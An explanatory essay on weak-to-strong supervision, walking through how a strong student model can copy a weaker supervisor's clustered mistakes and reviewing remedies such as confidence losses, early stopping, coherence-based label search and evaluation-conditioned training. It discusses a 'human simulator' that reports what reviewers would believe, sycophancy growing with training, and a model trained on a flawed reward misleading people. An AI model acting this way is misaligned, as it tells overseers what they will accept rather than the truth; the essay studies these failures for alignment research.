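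The student can move towards whatever the supervisor wrongly accepts, as with the faulty verifier that always accepts a certain layout. In the same study, a model trained on a different reward misled people far less often when it was wrong, which suggests that flaws in the original reward caused the problem.

The mistakes here depend on properties that the student can evidently give its answers. It is less clear from the error rates alone whether the mistakes form one recognisable region, such as answers with a confident tone or code that is hard to check. The study does show that a rater's accuracy before training can be a poor guide to their accuracy on the answers that training produces.

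### A model that predicts the rater

So far each bias has been a separate pattern that a student might or might not learn. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a more general possibility in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* as a contrast between two kinds of model. A direct translator reports what it represents internally as true, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the evidence they can see.

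Suppose reviewers judge whether each of 100 programs works. Seventy work, 20 have obvious bugs and 10 have bugs that no reviewer notices. The reviewers also press the wrong button 5% of the time. A direct translator gives the true answer every time, and a human simulator gives the answer the reviewers intend:

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with the reviewers' labels | 14% | 5% |
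| Error against the truth | 0% | 10% |

Both models disagree with the labels that contain random slips. The translator also disagrees with nearly every label on the 10 programs with hidden bugs, so plain training on the labels favours the simulator. Reviewing more programs only makes the simulator's lead more certain.

The simulator doesn't need a separate rule for every bias, because predicting the reviewers reproduces every mistake they share. It is an imitator in the sense used throughout, except that it ignores slips. It can also be consistent. If two programs are neighbours when they look alike to a reviewer, the simulator gives most neighbours the same answer. Expansion then fails, by the same derivation as for the row and the island, and the guarantee is lost.

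Suppose two programs count as neighbours whenever they do the same thing, however differently they are written. The simulator is then inconsistent, because its answer changes when a rewrite makes a hidden bug obvious, while the translator's answer stays the same. Correct labels on obvious bugs become evidence about hidden ones, and the theorem of Lang and colleagues may apply to the translator. Plain training still favours the simulator, though, because it doesn't penalise inconsistency and the simulator disagrees less with the supervisor's labels.

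Even without the guarantee, the student may not become a simulator of its supervisor. Training starts from an existing model and stops after a limited amount of data, so it does not always find the model with the lowest possible disagreement with the supervisor. Harris and colleagues note that neural networks tend to learn simpler functions first. If a pretrained model already has a clear concept of a working program, it may be simpler to learn whether a program works than whether a reviewer would think it works. Harris and colleagues expect systematic errors such as sycophancy to be harder to avoid, because a simple rule like agreeing with the user explains many of the labels.

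### Do stronger students imitate more?

How quickly a student learns to predict a human rater may depend on what it already knows about people. Burns and colleagues consider this one of the main differences between their experiments and human supervision. Their students' pretraining did not teach them to imitate smaller models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Small models may therefore be harder to copy than people, so results with small supervisors may be too optimistic. Burns and colleagues suggest checking this by having, for example, eight-year-olds supervise strong models.

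A Bayesian argument also predicts more imitation as the capability gap widens. In this argument, the student chooses among hypotheses about where the labels come from. If one of them is the supervisor's own procedure, enough labels will single it out. But the student may need to be much more capable than the supervisor before it has that hypothesis. For example, an annotator might switch unpredictably between two rules for judging reviews. A student that can represent each rule, but not the switching, cannot match the labels exactly and may settle on something closer to the truth. A much more capable student could model the switching as well. On this view, students correct supervisor errors at moderate gaps but imitate them at very large ones.

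The main counterevidence is that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes in the 2023 experiments, although those experiments used limited data and had models as supervisors. Stronger students are also likely to know more of the truth before training, and a student that rarely agreed with a false belief initially picks up much less of a given bias, as in the calculation with 30% and 1%.

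Evidence from models that people did supervise is mixed. Shapira and colleagues cite several studies in which sycophancy increased with preference training and with model size, the opposite of the trend Burns and colleagues found. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found rates of inappropriate agreement between 0.2% and 48% in 14 commercial and open models, with some Claude models near the bottom. The models differ in many ways besides size, and developers may have trained some of them specifically against sycophancy. So models trained on human feedback don't always copy this bias, but these results don't show whether they copy biases that nobody has noticed.

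Another difference is whether people have written down the truth. Web text contains common misconceptions and their corrections, so a pretrained model may already have learned the right answer even when a rater holds the misconception. Burns and colleagues worry that their student models benefited in this way, since pretraining probably included some of the test tasks in some form. For judgements that no person can make reliably, the text can contain people's mistakes without the corrections. A better answer would then have to come from something the model inferred, which Burns and colleagues expect to be harder to elicit. The case that students will imitate their supervisors' mistakes is therefore strongest on the tasks that motivated the research, while the evidence that students correct those mistakes comes mostly from tasks where people know the answers.

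### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose five annotators label five equally large groups of similar film reviews, and all the reviews in a group have the same true label. Each review goes to one annotator at random. The student learns the most common label in each group:

| How the annotators go wrong | Each annotator's accuracy | How often two annotators would agree | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
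| Random slips on one review in five | 80% | 68% | 0% |
| Each misreads a different group | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| All misread the same group | 80% | 100% | 20% |

In all three cases, the average accuracy is the same and 20% of the training labels are wrong. Agreement between annotators, a common check on label quality, is highest where the student does worst. The second row also depends on random assignment. If one annotator labelled a whole group alone and misread it, every label in that group would be wrong.

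Random slips and personal habits are the errors the student is most likely to average out, because they are in the minority among similar inputs. For personal habits, this holds only if many people with different habits label each kind of input.

Errors are more likely to persist when most raters share them and they correlate with something the student represents. Raters' preferences for longer answers and for answers that agree with them fit this description, as do the labelling errors on streetcars in CIFAR-100. When the student also writes the answers, such errors can grow during training.

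A student may not learn even these errors, because it may already know the correct answer or training may stop too soon. To predict what a student will learn, a developer would have to know which inputs the raters get wrong, how many raters get the same inputs wrong, and how sure the student was of the correct answer before training.

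## What can correct a mistake that its neighbours share?

In the ring example, the weak labels on the island and the links between neighbours are the same whether the supervisor is right or wrong, so a method that uses only those cannot reliably correct mistakes there. A remedy has to add information, such as what the student learned in pretraining, clean labels supplied by people, or their description of how the weak labels were produced.

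Training for more consistency adds nothing of this kind. Burns and colleagues had students rephrase each input and added a loss term that penalised different answers to the two versions. This brought no improvement on the language tasks they tried, and neither did stronger penalties on large weights or fine-tuning that restricts how each layer can change. Training only on the 5–20% of labels in each class on which the supervisor was most confident helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping at around 70–80%. If a supervisor is confident throughout a region it mislabels, filtering by its confidence keeps the mistakes.

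### Training the student partly on its own answers

The method that worked best on the language tasks in 2023 was an auxiliary confidence loss, which adds a second term to the training objective:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(f, f_w) + α × CE(f, f̂)

f is the student's probability that the answer is positive, f_w is the supervisor's probability, and f̂ is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, the usual measure of how badly a prediction fits a target. The objective is equivalent to training on the blended target (1 − α) × f_w + α × f̂. The weight α starts at zero and rises steadily over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

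Suppose a positive review gets a probability of only 0.2 from the supervisor. The student's target then depends on which way the student already leans:

| α | Target if the student leans positive | Target if the student leans negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.05 |

For the largest students, α reaches 0.375 after 10% of training. If a student still favours the right answer at that point, its target increasingly favours that answer too, but if it has already learned the mistake, its target is even further from the truth than the supervisor's label. The loss therefore corrects the clustered errors only if the student had the right answer from pretraining and did not lose it during early training on the wrong labels.

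With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. The gain came mainly from the student copying fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, the student's answers matched the truth more often than they matched its training labels.

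When the prompt stated the supervisor's answer, however, most of the gain disappeared, and the average PGR was 0.046 ± 0.108. The spread is wide because the loss still helped on several tasks. The calculation above suggests that the gain dropped because the student could copy the label almost immediately, and so favoured the wrong answer before α had risen far enough to protect the right one.

The rounding step is also vulnerable to clustered mistakes. Burns and colleagues set the cut-off so that exactly half of each batch counted as positive, which suited their balanced datasets. For unbalanced classes, they suggest estimating the share of positives from the weak labels, but a one-sided cluster of mistakes would distort that estimate. If 500 of 1,000 reviews are positive and the supervisor labels 100 of them negative but gets the rest right, a cut-off based on its labels would make 600 reviews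 negative. Even a student that ranked every review correctly would then have 100 positive reviews rounded to negative.

A developer can look for possible clustered errors without true labels by comparing the student's answers before training with its answers when α reaches its full value. If the student has switched to the supervisor's answer across a whole group of similar inputs, the loss will reinforce the switch. Only true labels from that group can show whether the switch was a mistake.

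Another way to draw on pretraining is bootstrapping, in which a slightly larger model trains on the supervisor's labels and then labels data for the next larger one. With two intermediate models, this clearly improved PGR on chess puzzles, where plain training worked badly when the gap between supervisor and student was large. Preliminary tests showed only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling. Bootstrapping helps if each model corrects some mistakes before passing on its labels, but if an intermediate model copies a cluster of errors, the next model trains on them.

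These gains have not carried over everywhere, as the low PGR that Wen, Qiu and colleagues reached with earlier methods on chat preferences suggests.

### Stopping before the student learns the mistake

Some students answer correctly early in training and copy the supervisor's mistakes later, so stopping before the copying starts would keep the correct answers. Knowing when to stop is difficult. A common rule is to stop when the student best matches labels it has not trained on, but in weak-to-strong learning those labels also come from the supervisor.

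Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 20% of inputs and the student starts out right on all of them. If the mistakes are random, a student that later memorises them might become wrong on 10% of new inputs. If they form a cluster, the student might later copy the whole cluster:

| Supervisor's mistakes | Agreement with new weak labels, early | Agreement with new weak labels, late | Checkpoint the rule picks |
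|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% | 74% | Early |
| Clustered | 80% | 100% | Late |

The rule works for random mistakes because memorising them does not help predict new ones. A clustered mistake carries over to new inputs, so the student that copies it scores better.

This explains why the best version needs true labels. On language tasks, stopping training at the highest true accuracy gave a PGR about 10 points higher than stopping by the weak labels. For large gaps between supervisor and student, the advantage was about 15 points with plain training but only about 5 with the confidence loss, which had already reduced the copying.

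A few clean labels could replace the full set, but some have to come from the suspect region. A checkpoint that copies the supervisor's errors in a region with 2% of the inputs, but is three points more accurate elsewhere, has higher average accuracy than one that corrects those errors, so a random sample would tend to favour it.

Early stopping also depends on the student learning the truth before the mistake. An error that is easy to learn, such as the one planted on the longest prompts, leaves less time to stop. If clean labels from a region show that the student was wrong at every checkpoint, no stopping rule would have helped there.

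### Fine-tuning on unlabelled text

The student may have learned the relevant concept in pretraining without representing it prominently. Generative fine-tuning is meant to make the concept more prominent by training the student to predict text from the task, without labels. Burns and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a language model trained on online reviews learns to represent their sentiment clearly.

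They tested the idea on reward modelling, the task where plain training had worked worst. The student first trained on the text of conversations and candidate replies, without labels showing which reply people preferred, and then on the weak labels. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the comparison model trained on true labels got the same extra step. Also stopping training early, at a point chosen using true labels, brought PGR to about 30–40%.

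Burns and colleagues point out that the text may have carried some information about quality, since people or stronger models had written some of the replies. They suggest collecting replies only from weaker models.

Harris and colleagues cite the result to support their simplicity argument, according to which generative fine-tuning would help by making the true pattern simpler to learn.

Generative fine-tuning on unlabelled text could also make the supervisor's mistake easier to learn. Film reviews contain genre as well as sentiment, and chatbot conversations contain length and flattery as well as quality. If the supervisor mislabels all horror reviews, a student that represents genre more clearly may learn that exception more easily. The method therefore assumes that the unlabelled text strengthens the student's representation of the truth more than its representation of whatever identifies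 the mistakes. If a student copies more of the supervisor's labels in a suspect region after generative fine-tuning than it does without it, that assumption is wrong for the task.

### Retraining on the student's most confident examples

Liu and colleagues designed a remedy for the mismatched image backgrounds in their theory. After training the student on the supervisor's labels, they keep the fraction of inputs on which the student is most confident. They then retrain the student on those inputs, still with the supervisor's labels, using a loss called generalised cross-entropy:

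loss = (1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability the student gives to the supervisor's label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches zero, the formula becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, each label's pull on the student shrinks by the factor p^q. With q = 0.7, a label to which the student gives a probability of 0.9 keeps 93% of its pull, and one to which it gives 0.01 keeps 4%. Labels that the student confidently contradicts thus have little effect.

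The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and type of imbalance. The relative improvement, averaged over model pairs, ranged from 4.3% on a set of faces to 11.7% on a set of objects with varied backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst group in the birds dataset rose by 21%.

Liu and colleagues also removed each ingredient in turn. The table gives the resulting loss of average accuracy, in percentage points, across the four datasets:

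| Supervisor's labelled data | Without the special loss | Without selecting confident examples |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1.0–3.5 | 2.8–5.0 |
| Imbalanced | 0.5–1.0 | 2.7–5.1 |

Where the supervisor had learned to rely on the background, most of the benefit came from selecting examples. The selected set contained fewer photographs with unusual backgrounds, which brought the mix closer to the supervisor's training data. The gain therefore seems to come largely from leaving out inputs that the supervisor often mislabels, rather than correcting their labels. Burns and colleagues had found no improvement from generalised cross-entropy on its own, which is consistent with selection producing much of the gain.

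In the imbalanced case, 32 of 35 combinations improved, and the other three were the only failures. They do not show whether the student was confidently wrong, but that is the obvious danger for this method. A confidently wrong student gives high probability to the wrong labels it has learned, so the method selects those labels and the special loss barely reduces their influence.

Selection can even make things worse, as on the ring with a row of 20 mistakes. The neighbourhood vote there is unanimous everywhere except at eight inputs around the two ends of the row, so a student that follows the vote is least confident at those eight. Discarding them leaves 16 mistakes among 92 inputs. It also opens a gap on each side of the row too wide for any neighbour link to cross, so no link connects the remaining mistakes to correctly labelled inputs.

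Retraining assumes that the student is less confident where the supervisor is wrong. A developer can test this by getting clean labels for samples of the kept and discarded inputs. If the weak labels are wrong as often in the kept set as in the discarded set, selection is not lowering the error rate.

### Searching for the most coherent labels

A more radical approach ignores the supervisor's labels and asks which labelling the pretrained model itself would predict. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their method Internal Coherence Maximization. It searches for a set of labels D with the highest score

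U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures mutual predictability. The model predicts each example's label from all the other examples and their labels, and P(D) is the sum of the log probabilities it assigns to the labels in D. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as correct. The constant α (unrelated to the weight in the confidence loss) sets the balance between the two terms.

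The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes if the score falls, though less often as the search goes on.

With Llama models, this came close to training on true labels:

| Task | Accuracy with true labels | Accuracy with the method's labels |
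|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Judging answers to questions with common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Telling an author's gender from a blog post | 80.5% | 79.7% |

Human annotators were only about 60% accurate on the blog posts. The method reached 68.0% accuracy in choosing the better of two chatbot replies, compared with 65.5% for training on crowdworkers' choices. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used it to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

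The method can only find concepts the model already has. In a test designed to make it fail, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing. Starting from entirely wrong labels caused only a moderate drop in accuracy, because the search can revise early labels.

Even so, a coherent set of mistakes can pass the test. Take 100 reviews, 20 of them about horror films, and compare the true labels with a labelling that is wrong on every horror review. Neither contains a logical contradiction, as long as each review has one label, so only predictability separates them. Suppose the model gives each true label a probability of 0.95. The score for the wrong labelling then depends on how readily the model predicts a wrong label for one horror review after seeing the other 19:

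| Labelling | Probability of each horror label | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.95 | −5.1 |
| Horror reviews wrong | 0.60 | −14.3 |
| Horror reviews wrong | 0.97 | −4.7 |

In the second row, the model's knowledge of sentiment outweighs the pattern in the labels, so the correct labelling is more predictable. In the last row, the mistaken labelling is more predictable because "horror reviews count as negative" is an easy rule for the model to learn. If the model has no knowledge about an island, both labellings are equally predictable.

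*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) formalises this dependence by treating coherence as the joint likelihood of the model's behaviours. Maximising coherence therefore favours the labelling with the shortest description under the pretrained model. The paper applies this account to several related methods and argues that a pretrained model is the best prior available in practice. But its guarantee is relative to that prior, so a misconception with a short description under the prior will also score well.

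In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether elicitation methods follow other patterns instead of the truth. They gave models a correct and an incorrect solution to each maths problem and altered one at random. For example, they stated that a character in the prompt agreed with it, so a method that followed the character would be right half the time. They also used political statements that a model could sort by factual accuracy or by political leaning, and news comments with several kinds of incivility.

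Most methods found the most prominent pattern, regardless of which one the prompt asked for. They did well when asked to identify political leaning or toxicity, but badly when those patterns competed with the intended one. No method did well reliably, and combining several predictors only partly helped. Canavan and colleagues replaced the search used by Wen, Ankner and colleagues with a procedure that needs less computation and that earlier work had found about as accurate, so their results are only indirect evidence about the original method.

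The good result on common misconceptions shows that a widespread human mistake does not always prevail over the truth. Coherence methods assume that the truth is the most predictable pattern in the data, and repeating the search from different starting labels partly tests this assumption. If the runs settle on different labellings with similar scores, the model has more than one coherent reading of the task. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the assumption holds, because they can also agree on a prominent mistake.

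### Placing clean labels in suspect regions

Clean labels supply the missing information directly, and they are much more useful if the developer knows which examples to label. Suppose a developer sorts the data into 50 equal groups by the student's representation and obtains three clean labels from each. If the supervisor has mislabelled an entire group, all three clean labels will differ from the supervisor's. Labelling 150 examples chosen at random would probably miss some of the groups.

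This works only if the groups match the pattern of the mistakes. If a developer instead grouped the film reviews by kind of praise, three clean labels per group would expose a mistake in only about half the groups, and the mistakes would look random.

Correcting a single wrong label in the training set may achieve little. If the developer corrects one of the island's 20 wrong labels, a consistent student still fits the data best by getting the whole island wrong, unless the clean label counts more than 19 times as much as a weak one. The developer can instead relabel the whole group to match its clean labels, but this assumes that every example in the group has the same true label. If 70% of the group is positive, relabelling all of it positive makes 30% of its labels wrong.

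A developer can also use clean labels to retrain only the student's final layer, because fine-tuning on weak labels made the true answers easier to read from the student's representation in the 2023 experiments. Those experiments do not show how few clean labels are needed, or whether the gain extended to clustered mistakes. If the student's representation no longer separates correct from incorrect answers in the region, a new final layer cannot recover the distinction.

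Developers who know which inputs belong to a minority group often give that group more weight in training. If a weak supervisor mislabels most photographs of camels on pasture, giving them more weight also gives its mistakes more weight, so the group's weak labels need checking first.

For some tasks, people can provide clean labels only for easy inputs. Canavan and colleagues took classifiers trained on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger and tested them on harder problems. On the difficult datasets, these classifiers were no more reliable than the unsupervised methods, and combining the two approaches removed only part of the loss. Detecting the failure of any clean-label method requires measuring its error on fresh clean labels from the region itself, because accuracy elsewhere is weak evidence of accuracy there.

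### Describing the evaluator

A developer may know what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes without finding each one. Evaluation-conditioned training, which Harris and colleagues proposed in August 2026, adds a description of the evaluator to every training prompt. At deployment, the developer replaces that description with one of an ideal evaluator, hoping that the student has learned how feedback varies with the evaluator and can generalize to an evaluator not seen in training.

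They ran two small experiments. In one, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on responses to political questions, written from four progressive or conservative editorial viewpoints. Each training prompt named the viewpoint, and the deployment prompt described an unbiased evaluator. In the other, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model checked a user's answer to a one-digit addition, with a reward that sometimes favoured agreeing with a wrong answer. Its prompt gave the evaluator's "suggestibility" as a percentage, which Harris and colleagues set to 0% at deployment. A control condition in each experiment used descriptions that did not match the feedback:

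| | Matching description | No description | Mismatched description | Before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed political responses | 64.8% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 82.0% |
| Agreement with wrong sums | 21.6% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 47.4% |

The mismatched descriptions gave no benefit, so the content of the description mattered, not just the extra text. But in the political experiment the untrained model was the most even-handed, and the method only limited the damage from biased data. A related model graded the responses, which may have favoured some styles. In the arithmetic experiment the results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points. The model learned to follow the description in six of nine runs and kept agreeing with the user in the other three.

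The arithmetic reward also made the problem easier than an isolated region would. When the user's sum was wrong, saying so earned 1 and agreeing earned a value s, which varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. The two answers earned the same on average across all prompts, so the reward did not favour the truth for a model without the description. With the description, the model could learn that honesty earned more whenever the suggestibility was below 67%, as it was in half the training prompts. The deployment label of 0% extended a pattern that already rewarded the truth. Harris and colleagues also chose which version of the model to keep by testing it at a label of 17%, within the range they had excluded from training.

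On an island where every evaluator makes the same mistake, the training data contain no such pattern. The description would have to name the fault, for example that the labeller counts two words instead of reading the review, and the student would have to use what it knows from pretraining to work out which labels to distrust. The description can't include a fault that nobody has noticed. Harris and colleagues accept that descriptions will be imperfect, but argue that it is easier to describe accurately how one gives feedback than to give accurate feedback.

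They also note that a model might discount an evaluator that does not exist and answer as it would for the real ones. A developer can test part of this without true labels by changing the description and seeing whether the answers change, as they did in the successful runs. If the answers stay the same, the student is ignoring the description. Even if they change, they may still be wrong in the region that matters, and the developer needs clean labels from that region to find out.
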